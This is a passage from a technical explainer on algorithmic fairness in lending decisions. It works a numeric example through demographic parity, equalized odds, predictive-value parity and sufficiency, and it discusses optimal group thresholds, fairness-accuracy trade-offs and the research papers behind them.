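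Under the two error-rate constraints, the multiplier changes the value of a repaid loan or a default. A repaid loan in A raises A's TPR by 1/59, so under equal opportunity the multiplier lowers the value of each repaid loan in A and raises the value of each one in B. Under equal FPRs, the same adjustments apply to defaults.

| Constraint | Values that lead to the same rule | Price of the last percentage point | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B |
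|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Charge of 0.25 on every loan in A, bonus of 0.25 on every loan in B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity | Repaid loan worth 0.65 in A and 1.5 in B, instead of 1 | 0.205 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Equal FPRs | Default costs 2.22 in A and 1 in B, instead of 1.5 | 0.295 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The cutoffs are nearly the same, but of the 30 people in B at exactly 0.5, the lender approves all 30 under demographic parity, 23.6 under equal opportunity and 20.8 under equal FPRs.

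Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban put this in general form in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. Their starting point is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. A researcher wants the test that detects a real effect most often while raising false alarms at no more than a set rate. A lender wants the rule that earns the most while keeping a disparity at a set level. In both problems the objective and the constraint are sums over individual cases, so the solution selects every case whose contribution to the objective exceeds a multiplier times its contribution to the constraint. For a decision-maker with break-even score c, this means selecting a person if

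s > c + t × w,

where w is the amount by which selecting that person adds to the disparity and t is the multiplier, rescaled. The disparity never rises as t increases, so a computer can find the right t by repeatedly halving an interval.

Under demographic parity, w is 1 divided by the group's share of the population, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the thresholds for a break-even score of 0.5, which move in opposite directions and further in the smaller group. If A were 90% of applicants and B 10%, B's threshold would move nine times as far as A's, because one loan changes a small group's selection rate much more. With three or more groups, each threshold has its own shift, and the shifts weighted by group size sum to zero.

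The multiplier can be positive or negative, depending on which group would otherwise have the higher rate. In *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), it is the difference between two multipliers, one for the limit on the disparity in each direction.

Because the constraint is equivalent to a change in values, a lender can apply it while training its model, instead of at the moment of decision, by penalizing errors differently in each group. Zeng and colleagues also show how to resample the training data, with fewer repayers and more defaulters from the group whose cutoff should rise, so that an ordinary classifier trained on the new data reproduces the best fair rule. In theory, all these methods lead to the same decisions.

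### Equalized odds and the two ROC curves

Equalized odds requires both the FPR and the TPR to be equal across groups. The problem is easier to see on a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Each cutoff gives a group one point, and together these points form the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

| People approved | A: FPR | A: TPR | B: FPR | B: TPR |
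|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.678 | 0.068 | 0.390 |
| Score 0.5 and above | 0.610 | 0.932 | 0.322 | 0.756 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines join the points because the lender can approve a random fraction of the people at the next score. It can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by making its decisions more random. On the diagonal, it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. It cannot get above the curve with the information it has.

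Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on this graph, and equal FPRs require them to be on the same vertical line. Equalized odds requires both, so the groups must be at the same point. That point must lie in the region under both curves. Hardt and colleagues show that the best rule is on the upper-left edge of this region, which follows whichever curve is lower.

The lender's unconstrained point for A, with an FPR of 0.244 and a TPR of 0.678, is outside the region because B's curve reaches a TPR of only 0.644 at that FPR. This is why the lender can keep all its loans in A under either error-rate constraint alone but not under both.

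To find the best point, note that the two groups together contain 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. If both groups have the same rates, the lender earns

100 × TPR − 150 × FPR.

Moving to the right along the edge is worthwhile as long as the TPR rises more than 1.5 times as fast as the FPR.

1. At first A's curve is the lower one. It rises 2.78 times as fast as the FPR, so the lender keeps going.
2. A's curve then meets the second stretch of B's curve. The first is TPR = 2.780 × FPR, and the second is TPR = 0.293 + 1.439 × FPR. They cross at an FPR of 0.218 and a TPR of 0.607.
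3. Beyond the crossing, the edge follows B's curve, which rises only 1.44 times as fast. The lender stops at the crossing.

This is the same selection used earlier to design calibrated scores for the lender. It leads to 44.8 loans in A and 37.8 in B, which together earn 27.9. About five applicants in A with a score of 0.8 are denied a loan on which the lender would have earned 0.5. The lender has to choose them at random, because nothing it knows distinguishes them from the other 45.

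### When equalized odds needs a lottery

The example needs a lottery only because some scores are tied. The best point is on both curves, so if scores were spread continuously, one fixed cutoff in each group would reach it. At other points on the edge, one group's curve is strictly above the other's, so the group with the higher curve has to be at a point below its own curve, which no single cutoff can reach. Hardt and colleagues solve this by mixing two cutoffs. The lender approves everyone above the higher cutoff, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by a weighted coin toss in between.

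This can be very costly if the lender knows little about one group. Suppose it could only score everyone in B at the base rate, 0.41. B's curve would be the diagonal, so to satisfy equalized odds, the lender would have to approve repayers and defaulters at equal rates in A as well, even though its scores for A are as good as before. Lending this way would lose money on average, so the lender would do best to lend to nobody, giving up the 25 it could earn in A. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the lender a strong reason to collect better data on the group it predicts worst.

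Zeng and colleagues state that one fixed cutoff per group is enough under equalized odds if the constraint allows some difference, however small, between the groups' rates, but this can't be true for all groups. If one group's curve is well below the other's, fixed cutoffs bring the groups' rates close together only near the corners of the graph, where the lender approves almost nobody or almost everybody. A rule that mixes cutoffs can bring the rates together in the middle, where the lender may earn much more.

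### The losses compared

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Earned in A | Earned in B | Total | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Equal FPRs | 50 | 40.8 | 25 | 4.8 | 29.8 | 5.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 43.6 | 25 | 4.1 | 29.1 | 5.9 |
| Equalized odds | 44.8 | 37.8 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

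The losses range from 15% to 21% of the unconstrained earnings. Equalized odds can never cost less than either of the two constraints it combines, but the rest of the order depends on these applicants and this break-even score. If B's scores were uninformative, as in the case above, demographic parity would cost less than equalized odds, because 50 loans in each group would still earn 1.25 in total.

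Equalized odds is the only constraint here that reduces lending in A. Under the others, A's applicants keep every loan they would get without a constraint, and the lender's entire loss comes from unprofitable loans in B.

### When the rule may not use group membership

All these solutions require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat people with the same score differently because of it, which the law may forbid. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, cite the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions. They study "group-blind" rules, where the group is known for the past cases used to build the rule but is not available when the rule is applied.

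Without a fairness constraint, the lender in the example loses nothing by ignoring group membership, because a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. In the credit-score data of Hardt and colleagues, the same score implied slightly different chances of repayment across races, but a single cutoff for everyone still earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. That cutoff also left large gaps between races in the share of creditworthy people who qualified.

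If selection rates must be equal, a lender that sees only the scores does best by lending to nobody. Approving everyone at 0.8 makes A's selection rate 30 points higher than B's. Approving everyone at 0.5 doesn't change the gap, since each group has 30 people at that score. Only loans at 0.2 can close it, and the lender would have to approve the same fraction of people at 0.2 as at 0.8. It would then lose twice as much at 0.2 as it earned at 0.8. Lending to nobody is also the best option under equal opportunity and equal FPRs. Each of these constraints therefore costs the lender all 35, compared with between 5.2 and 7.5 when it can see the group.

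A blind lender can earn more if it has other information that correlates with group membership. Suppose it also knows where applicants live, and at every score, 80% of A's members live in the north and 80% of B's live in the south. Where people live has no bearing on whether they repay. The best rule under demographic parity now approves everyone in the south with a score of 0.5 or more, and two thirds of those in the north with a score of 0.8. The selection rate is 0.427 in both groups, and the lender earns 20.2.

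The lender uses the same formula as before, but with an estimate of the person's group instead of the group itself. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints*, the amount w that a person adds to the disparity depends on how likely they are to belong to each group, given everything else in their file. The threshold therefore varies from person to person, as Menon and Williamson also found. It is 0.80 for someone in the north with a score of 0.8, who has a 91% chance of belonging to A, and 0.45 for someone in the south with a score of 0.5, who has an 80% chance of belonging to B. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar individual corrections for cases with several protected characteristics.

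Wrong guesses about group membership account for the difference between 27.5 and 20.2. Hou and Zhang attribute the loss from blindness to the same kind of error. They also find that when the constraint is very strict and the lender has to learn the rule from limited data, a blind rule may lose nearly all its predictive value.

Wrong guesses also affect applicants. The lender refuses one or two of the four people in B who have a score of 0.8 and live in the north, and whoever is refused would have had a loan without the constraint. Six people in A with a score of 0.5 get a loan because they live in the south. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, demonstrate this with simulated hiring data. Past employers in the simulation hired on work experience alone, and women had less of it on average, about 5 years against 11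 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair. A group-blind method trained to equalize hiring rates began to favour long hair, so it rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired and accepted some long-haired men whom the unconstrained model would have rejected.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a blind rule cannot be more accurate than separate group thresholds with the same selection rates. The thresholds select the highest-scoring people in each group, so any other choice of the same number of people must include someone with a lower score. The two kinds of rule are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

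That happens when the other data reveal the group completely. A flexible enough method would then find the two group thresholds by itself. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained model that applied a different threshold to each group even though the group was not an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly. They also warn that banning the group as an input, while requiring equal rates, rewards a company for collecting data that predict the group but not the outcome. In the lending example, knowing where applicants live is worth 20.2 to the blind lender, although it does not help predict who will repay.

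## Why do equal predictive values lead to different rules?

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all increase lending in group B. Requiring equal positive predictive values (PPV) and equal false omission rates (FOR) can reduce it, and can make it profitable to refuse the applicants most likely to repay. This is because PPV is the repayment rate among approved applicants, so the lender can adjust it by approving different people, including some who are less likely to repay. A true positive rate is computed over all the repayers in a group, and the lender can't change who they are.

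### Why one cutoff gives unequal predictive values

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) show in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that when scores are calibrated, a group's PPV is the average score of the people approved, and its FOR is the average score of the people refused. A common cutoff sets the lowest score that gets a loan, but the average score above it depends on how many people in the group have each score. The lender's best unconstrained rule satisfies PPV parity only because all its borrowers have a score of 0.8. Canetti and colleagues prove that for some score distributions, the only common cutoff that equalizes PPV is one that selects only people with the top score.

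When a default costs 0.9 instead of 1.5, the lender also approves people with a score of 0.5. They are most of its borrowers in B but not in A, so PPV is 0.62 in B and 0.6875 in A. A loan earns 0.62 at a score of 0.8, earns 0.05 at 0.5 and loses 0.52 at 0.2. The lender could equalize the PPVs by approving people at 0.2 in A, but refusing people at 0.5 in B costs much less. It therefore refuses 18 of the 30 people in B with a score of 0.5, while still approving everyone in A with that score. This raises B's PPV to 0.6875 and reduces the lender's earnings of 46.4 by 0.9.

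Equalizing positive predictive value (PPV) holds the group with the lower base rate to a stricter standard for a positive classification. Canetti and colleagues call this "socially unsatisfying" and expect it to be common, since it happens whenever one group's scores are generally higher than the other's. They also found it in the COMPAS data, where a positive classification means high risk, so equalizing PPV made the rule more lenient for white defendants.

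### Upper-bound thresholds

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the best rule under PPV parity. The argument below uses the lender in the example, with defaults again costing 1.5.

1. Fix a PPV of v for both groups. A loan then earns 2.5v − 1.5 on average, whoever the borrowers are.
2. If that amount is positive, the lender wants as many borrowers as possible in each group, provided that their average score is v.
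3. Approving everyone gives an average equal to the group's base rate. If v is above the base rate, the lender has to raise the average, and it needs the fewest refusals if it refuses the lowest scores. The result is an ordinary lower-bound threshold.
4. If v is below the base rate, the lender has to lower the average, and it needs the fewest refusals if it refuses the highest scores. The result is an upper-bound threshold.
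5. The lender repeats this for every v and picks the most profitable.

Under demographic parity, the lender could always gain by replacing a borrower who has a 0.2 probability of repaying with one who has a 0.8 probability. Under PPV parity, the lender can't make that exchange because it would change the PPV. FOR parity works the same way with approvals and refusals reversed, and it can also lead to an upper-bound threshold.

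Baumann and colleagues illustrate the result with three simulated populations. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the break-even score is 0.3.

| Population | Group | Base rate | PPV with a common cutoff of 0.3 | Who gets a loan under PPV parity | PPV under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower base rate | 0.58 | 0.65 | Scores above 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Higher base rate | 0.60 | 0.63 | Scores above 0.33 | 0.64 |
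| 2 | Lower base rate | 0.39 | 0.51 | Scores above 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Higher base rate | 0.60 | 0.63 | Scores above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Lower base rate | 0.39 | 0.51 | Scores above 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Higher base rate | 0.60 | 0.63 | Scores below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In population 1, the group with the lower base rate has the higher PPV because its scores are more spread out, and it gets the more lenient cutoff. In population 2, the base rates are far apart, so the lender approves nearly everyone in the group with the higher base rate and becomes much stricter with the other group.

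Population 3 has the same score distributions as population 2, but the stronger group is only a tenth the size of the weaker one. Raising the cutoff for the large group would now make the lender give up too many profitable loans. The lender instead settles on a PPV of 0.56, which is below the small group's base rate of 0.60. The lender can get the small group's PPV that low only by refusing some good applicants, so it rejects people in that group with scores above 0.84 and lends to those with scores near zero.

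Baumann and colleagues say that a rule satisfies within-group fairness if everyone it selects in a group has a higher score than everyone it rejects in that group. An upper-bound threshold violates this completely, because everyone it selects has a lower score than everyone it rejects.

### When does this happen?

*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng) gives a condition that rules out upper-bound thresholds. If the lowest group PPV under the best unconstrained rule is at least as high as the highest base rate, every best rule under PPV parity has ordinary lower-bound thresholds. This condition always holds when no group's base rate exceeds the break-even score, as in the lending example, where the base rates are 0.59 and 0.41 and the break-even score is 0.6. Upper-bound thresholds are thus mainly a risk where mistaken approvals do little harm.

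When the condition fails, group sizes determine whether there is an upper-bound threshold. The condition fails in both population 2 and population 3 (0.51 is less than 0.60), but only population 3 has such a threshold. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical assumption, ordinary thresholds stop being optimal once the group with the lower PPV makes up a large enough share of the population. They also checked the condition for a model that predicts 27 attributes of faces in celebrity photographs, with gender as the group. The condition failed only for the attribute "young".

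The lending example can be pushed into this territory. Suppose a default cost only 0.2, so that even a loan at a score of 0.2 made a small profit, and suppose that B had 3,000 applicants with the same mix of scores while A still had 100. The lender would like to approve everyone, but the PPVs would then be 0.59 and 0.41. It has two main options:

- Approve all of A and raise B's PPV to 0.59, by refusing about 1,385 people in B with a score of 0.2. Each of these loans would have earned 0.04, so this costs 55.
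- Approve all of B and lower A's PPV to 0.41, by refusing about 46 of the 50 people in A with a score of 0.8. Each of these loans would have earned 0.76, so this costs 35.

The second option is cheaper. Everyone in A with a score of 0.2 or 0.5 gets a loan, along with about four of the 50 best applicants.

If the positive decision is a burden, the same logic works against the group with the higher base rate. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data and considered a court that regards releasing a reoffender as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. Without a constraint, the court does best to detain everyone whose probability of reoffending is above 0.15. Under PPV parity, it detains white defendants above 0.27 and almost all non-white defendants, those above 0.05. If non-white defendants were a much smaller group, the court would do best under PPV parity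 to release the non-white defendants with the highest risk.

### FOR parity in the lending example

With the original default cost of 1.5, the lender's best rule already satisfies PPV parity, so only FOR parity reduces its utility. Those refused in A would have repaid at a rate of 0.38, compared with 0.3125 in B. To close this gap with the smallest loss, the lender approves 18 more people in A with a score of 0.5, which lowers A's FOR to 0.3125. Each of these loans loses 0.25 on average, so the fairness loss is 4.5.

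Loans in A rise from 50 to 68, and loans in B stay at 20. A's refused applicants are better on average than B's, so by this measure the lender treats A too harshly.

The extra loans also lower A's PPV to 0.72, which breaks PPV parity. A lender who must satisfy sufficiency, meaning both parities at once, needs a different solution.

### Which pairs of PPV and FOR are attainable?

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, turn sufficiency into a problem of geometry. They start from the same equation that puts demographic parity and sufficiency in conflict, with m for the selection rate:

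base rate = m × PPV + (1 − m) × FOR.

On a graph with PPV on the horizontal axis and FOR on the vertical axis, all the pairs possible at a given m lie on a straight line through the point where both equal the base rate. The lender reaches that point by choosing borrowers at random. Approving the top-scoring fraction m takes the lender furthest from that point, to the highest PPV and the lowest FOR. The lender can reach any point in between by deciding some cases on score and others by lottery.

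Repeating this for every m gives the region of attainable pairs for the group. Its edge consists of the lower-bound threshold rules, with a lottery among people at the cutoff where necessary. In group B, the edge has three parts:

- While the lender approves only people with a score of 0.8, PPV stays at 0.8 and FOR falls from 0.41 to 0.3125.
- As it adds the people at 0.5, both rates fall along a curve, to a PPV of 0.62 and a FOR of 0.2.
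- As it adds the people at 0.2, FOR stays at 0.2 and PPV falls to 0.41.

The edge for A has the same shape, but one corner is at a PPV of 0.8 and a FOR of 0.38, and the other is at a PPV of 0.6875 and a FOR of 0.2.

Sufficiency requires both groups to have the same PPV and the same FOR, so this pair of values must lie in both groups' regions. Except under lotteries and rules that favour the worse applicants, a group's PPV is above its base rate and its FOR is below it. A shared PPV must therefore be above the higher base rate, and a shared FOR below the lower one. In the example, PPV must be between 0.59 and 0.8 (the top score), and FOR between 0.2 (the bottom score) and 0.41.

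A wider base-rate gap narrows both ranges. If A's base rate were above 0.8, the two regions would no longer overlap, because approved applicants in A would repay more often than the best applicants in B. The only rules left would be those Benger and Ligett call degenerate. These approve everyone or no one in at least one group, so that group has no FOR or no PPV to compare. Lending to everyone in A and nobody in B is one such rule, and it is available whatever the base rates and scores are. It satisfies sufficiency because the decision already reveals the group, so knowing the group adds no information about repayment.

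The equation also shows how sufficiency affects selection rates. If both groups have the same PPV and FOR, subtracting B's equation from A's gives

SR(A) − SR(B) = base-rate gap / (PPV − FOR).

Under sufficiency, the difference in selection rates between groups equals the base-rate gap divided by PPV − FOR. Because PPV − FOR is at most 1, this difference is at least as large as the base-rate gap, and it grows as predictions become less accurate.

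### The lender's best rule under sufficiency

For any number of loans, the lender earns more if its PPV is higher. The best rule therefore lies on the edge of the region that the two groups share. At each PPV, that edge is at the lowest FOR both groups can reach, which is the higher of their two minimums. Benger and Ligett's algorithm follows the edge piece by piece, starting a new piece wherever one group's cutoff reaches a new score or the two groups' curves cross. On each piece, the lender's loss has a simple formula, and its minimum is either at an endpoint or at a solution of a quadratic equation.

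In the lending example, the edge follows B's curve from a PPV of 0.62 to 0.71, then A's curve to 0.8, where it ends with a vertical stretch.

| PPV | FOR | Loans in A | Loans in B | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.20 | 92.9 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.6875 | 0.28 | 76.1 | 32 | 23.6 |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 50 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 46.2 | 0 | 23.1 |

The lender does best with a PPV of 0.8 and a FOR of 0.38. It keeps its 50 loans in A, but in B it uses a lottery to approve only 7.1 of the 20 people with a score of 0.8. The fairness loss is 6.4. The last row shows a degenerate rule that makes no loans in B.

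The lender would have earned 0.5 on each of the other 12.9 people in B with a score of 0.8. It refuses them to raise the share of B's refused applicants who would have repaid from 0.3125 to 0.38, the same as in A.

The contrast with the other constraints is sharp, even though the losses to the lender are similar.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 | 20 | 0 |
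| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 43.6 | 5.9 |
| Equalized odds | 44.8 | 37.8 | 7.1 |
| FOR parity | 68 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Sufficiency | 50 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The lender loses money under demographic parity and equal opportunity because it makes unprofitable loans in B, and under sufficiency because it turns down profitable loans there. The size of the fairness loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the group with the lower base rate gains or loses from the constraint.

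Baumann and colleagues prove, for continuous scores, that the best rule under sufficiency violates within-group fairness in every group but one. The exception is a point where the groups' curves cross, which here is the row with a PPV of 0.71 and a FOR of 0.29. There, the lender approves everyone with a score of 0.8 in both groups and some of those at 0.5, chosen by lottery. The lender earns 27.5, only 1.1 less than under the best rule, and makes four times as many loans in B. A lender who cares only about earnings would not choose this rule, but a regulator who wanted sufficiency might well prefer it.

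Benger and Ligett suggest finding such alternatives by searching the rules that satisfy sufficiency for the one that deviates least from equalized odds. They measure deviation by how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. In the lending example, the chosen rule is the one at the crossing point. In the COMPAS data, it is also the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency, and it is almost as accurate as the best unconstrained rule.

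### Leaving some decisions open

The lender could avoid these refusals by not deciding every case itself. Canetti and colleagues propose two cutoffs for each group. The lender approves applicants above the upper cutoff, refuses those below the lower one, and passes everyone in between to another decision-maker. If the same scores occur in each group, suitable cutoffs can make both PPV and FOR equal across groups among the cases the lender decides.

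In the lending example, the lender could approve everyone with a score of 0.8, defer 18 of the 30 people in A with a score of 0.5 and refuse everyone else. PPV would be 0.8 and FOR 0.3125 in both groups, and the lender would still earn 35 on its own decisions. But if a loan officer then refuses all 18, A's overall FOR goes back to 0.38, and if the officer approves them all, A's overall PPV falls to 0.72. Deferral helps only if the officer can find information that the scores don't reflect.

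On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues approximately equalized PPV and FOR by deferring fewer than 20% of cases, but the rule was still much stricter for Black defendants. Deferring people until both groups had the same mix of scores, as in a proposal Raghavan describes, also equalized the true and false positive rates among decided cases. This required deferring between 25% and 36% of cases, often people with very high or very low scores, for whom the model's predictions were relatively certain. Deferral can itself harm people, because a defendant may stay in jail until the next hearing and a poor applicant may be unable to wait for a loan.

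## What lies between full fairness and no constraint?

Demographic parity cuts the lender's earnings from 35 to 27.5, but a regulator could set a looser requirement. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long used an 80% rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Under this rule, the lender in the example would keep its 50 loans in A and make 40 in B, 20 more than it would make without a constraint. It would earn 30, and the gap between the selection rates would fall from 30 percentage points to 10.

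The lender can choose to close only part of the gap. Each point it closes lowers its utility by 0.25, so the frontier is a straight line from 35 with no constraint to 27.5 at parity. Intermediate points also matter in discrimination lawsuits. As Wilms and Heitz note, a court may have to determine whether a company could have reached its goal with less inequality, and the frontier gives the highest utility any rule could have achieved at each size of gap.

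### One threshold per group at every level of fairness

Wilms and Heitz prove that the rules on the frontier have a simple form under a wide range of fairness measures. They give applicants their own utilities, v₁₁, v₁₀, v₀₁ and v₀₀, for the same four results as the lender's. They then average these utilities within each group, either over all its members or only over those with a particular outcome or decision. If every loan is worth 1 to the applicant and every refusal 0, the average over all members is the selection rate and the average over repayers is the true positive rate.

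A fairness score is a single number computed from these averages. It is usually the difference between them, but it could also be the average of the worst-off group, as in John Rawls's theory of justice. The theorem states that every rule on the frontier has one deterministic threshold for each group, which may be a lower or an upper bound. The proof has two steps:

1. Take one group and hold its average benefit fixed. If the rule for this group is not a threshold, the lender can change its approval rates at two different scores so that the average benefit stays the same and its own utility rises. Where every loan benefits the borrower, this is the exchange already described, in which the lender swaps low scores for high ones. Where some loans harm the borrower, the lender may have to raise both approval rates or lower both.
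2. Suppose a rule on the frontier had no threshold in some group. The lender could replace that part of the rule with the threshold that gives the group the same average benefit. The fairness score would stay the same and the lender would earn more, so the original rule was not on the frontier after all.

Nothing in the second step requires the groups to be equal, so the theorem covers partial fairness too.

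The claim that the best rule is deterministic assumes that scores are distributed continuously. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) allows for tied scores and proves that the best rule has group thresholds, possibly with randomization at the threshold. Wilms and Heitz's proof also does not address an exception. If a loan's value to the borrower is always a fixed multiple of its value to the lender, no exchange gains anything, and rules without a threshold can do equally well.

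The frontier depends only on the groups' sizes and score distributions, the two utility matrices and the fairness score. A regulator could therefore measure how far any lending system is from the frontier without knowing how the system works. To find the frontier, Wilms and Heitz try about 1,000 values for each type of threshold in each group, some four million combinations for two groups, and keep those that no other combination beats.

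They also suggest that the score distributions are easier to estimate than each person's score. This may be too optimistic, because repayment records directly show only a group's base rate, and the obvious way to measure the spread of scores is still to build a good predictor. Better data about applicants would also change the distributions, which moves the frontier.

The theorem allows only one fairness score, so it does not cover equalized odds or sufficiency, which each require two equalities. The conclusion would be false for equalized odds, because the best rule sometimes has to randomize between two cutoffs within the same group.

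### When the frontier favours lower scores

Applicants have a break-even score too, at which a loan neither helps nor harms them on average:

(v₀₀ − v₁₀) / (v₁₁ − v₀₁ + v₀₀ − v₁₀).

Wilms and Heitz show that when fairness compares averages over all members of a group, upper-bound thresholds can be optimal only if this number is between 0 and 1. Otherwise a loan either helps people at every score or harms them at every score, and the best rule always has lower-bound thresholds.

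Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 1 from a loan they default on, so that borrowers break even when their probability of repayment is 0.5. Suppose also that a default costs the lender only 0.5.

| Score | Value of a loan to the lender | Value of a loan to the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.60 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5 and earns 64. The total benefit to applicants is 30 in A and 12 in B. The lender cannot raise B's total, because only people with a score of 0.8 gain from a loan and all of them already have one. To equalize the groups, it has to lower A's total by 18, and the cheapest way is as follows:

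- Lend to all 20 people in A with a score of 0.2. This lowers A's benefit by 12 and costs the lender 4.
- Refuse 10 of the 50 people in A with a score of 0.8. This lowers A's benefit by the remaining 6 and costs the lender 7.

Everyone in A now gets a loan except ten of the best applicants, and the lender earns 53. With lower-bound thresholds, it could equalize the groups only by cutting its loans in A to 20, which would earn it 35.5. B's applicants gain nothing either way. The lender achieves equality entirely by making A worse off, partly through loans it expects to harm the borrowers.

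Wilms and Heitz find the same pattern in a simulated population. They use the same values for the decision-maker and the people affected, and suggest medical treatment as a realistic case, since a treatment may save patients who have a disease and badly harm those who do not. Their two groups are equal in size, with continuous score distributions and base rates of 0.45 and 0.625. When the groups' average benefits are allowed to differ by 0.18 or more, the decision-maker uses lower-bound thresholds for both groups. At about 0.18, it selects everyone in the stronger group and uses a cutoff of 0.42 in the weaker one. To narrow the difference further, it rejects the people with the highest scores in the stronger group. When Wilms and Heitz measure fairness by selection rates instead, every point on the frontier uses lower-bound thresholds.

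### Why the first steps can be nearly free

For constraints on the difference between two rates, Menon and Williamson prove that the fairness loss is a convex function of how much fairness is required, so each further step towards equality adds at least as much loss as the one before. This is because the lender can always mix two rules. In the example, one rule has a gap of 20 points and earns 32.5, and another has no gap and earns 27.5. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between them gives a gap of 10 points and earns 30 on average, so the best rule with that gap earns at least 30. The proof does not extend to constraints on the ratio of two rates, such as the 80% rule.

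A lender with finer scores than those in the running example would have some applicants just above and just below the break-even score, and changing those decisions would cost it very little. To approximate the resulting loss, let D be the selection gap under the unconstrained rule and d the gap the regulator allows. Let a be the rate at which a loan's value rises with the score, which is 2.5 for the lender. Each group has a share w of the population and a density g at the break-even score, meaning the fraction of the group per unit of score.

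1. The lender raises the cutoff in A by x and lowers the cutoff in B by y. If the densities are roughly constant over these ranges, A's selection rate falls by g_A x and B's rises by g_B y. To reach the allowed gap, the lender needs g_A x + g_B y = D − d.
2. Changing the decision on someone whose score is z away from the break-even score costs az. The people affected in A are x/2 away on average, and those in B are y/2 away. The loss per applicant is therefore (a/2)(w_A g_A x² + w_B g_B y²).
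3. This is smallest when w_A x = w_B y.
4. Substituting these values of x and y gives

fairness loss ≈ a(D − d)² / [2(g_A/w_A + g_B/w_B)].

The loss grows with the square of the gap closed, so closing half the gap loses only a quarter as much utility as closing all of it. Suppose the lender starts with the same selection rates as in the running example, 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, but has applicants at every score. Between 0.45 and 0.75, each interval of 0.01 contains 1% of each group. Parity then requires a cutoff of 0.75 in A and 0.45 in B.

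| Selection gap allowed | Loss in the running example | Loss with evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| 25 points | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 20 points | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 points | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

With evenly spread scores, the first percentage point adds less than 0.01 to the loss and the last adds 0.37. The loss would halve if twice as many people in each group had scores in this range. It would also be smaller if one group were a small minority. If B were 10% of applicants instead of half, the formula would give a loss per applicant about 64% lower. But the approximation is poor when few people score near the break-even point, and in the running example nobody scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

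Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, study accuracy, for which the break-even score is 0.5. They prove that when a decision-maker relaxes demographic parity, each decision that changes back to its unconstrained outcome adds exactly |2s − 1| to the expected number of correct decisions, where s is the person's score. They conclude that scores should cluster near the cutoffs for full parity, since a small relaxation would then recover a lot of accuracy, and they train models to produce such scores.

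However, changing decisions for people near those cutoffs reduces utility the most. Clustering scores there makes relaxation valuable partly because it lowers the decision-maker's utility under full parity. A decision-maker who intends to depart only slightly from the unconstrained rule benefits more from having people near the break-even score.

### How closely outcome and group go together

Menon and Williamson also give a formula for the loss that does not need smooth distributions. It adds up how far the score of each person whose decision changes is from the break-even score, then multiplies the total by the slope a. Under demographic parity in the running example, 30 decisions change, each for someone 0.1 below the break-even score, so the loss is 30 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 7.5.

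The number of decisions that have to change depends on how closely a high chance of the outcome is associated with membership of one group, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. In the example, A's members make up 71% of the applicants above the break-even score and 38% of those below it. If the two percentages were equal, the unconstrained rule would already satisfy demographic parity.

They illustrate this with people spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has the outcome, and everyone above a point t belongs to a particular group. The decision-maker can see each person's position, so it can predict the outcome perfectly.

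- If t = 0, the members of the group are exactly the people with the outcome. The unconstrained selection gap is 100 points, and parity requires a wrong decision for half the population.
- If t = 0.5, the group is the top quarter of the line. All its members have the outcome, but so does a third of everyone else, which reduces the gap to 67 points. The decision-maker can reach parity by rejecting two thirds of the group, or one sixth of the population.

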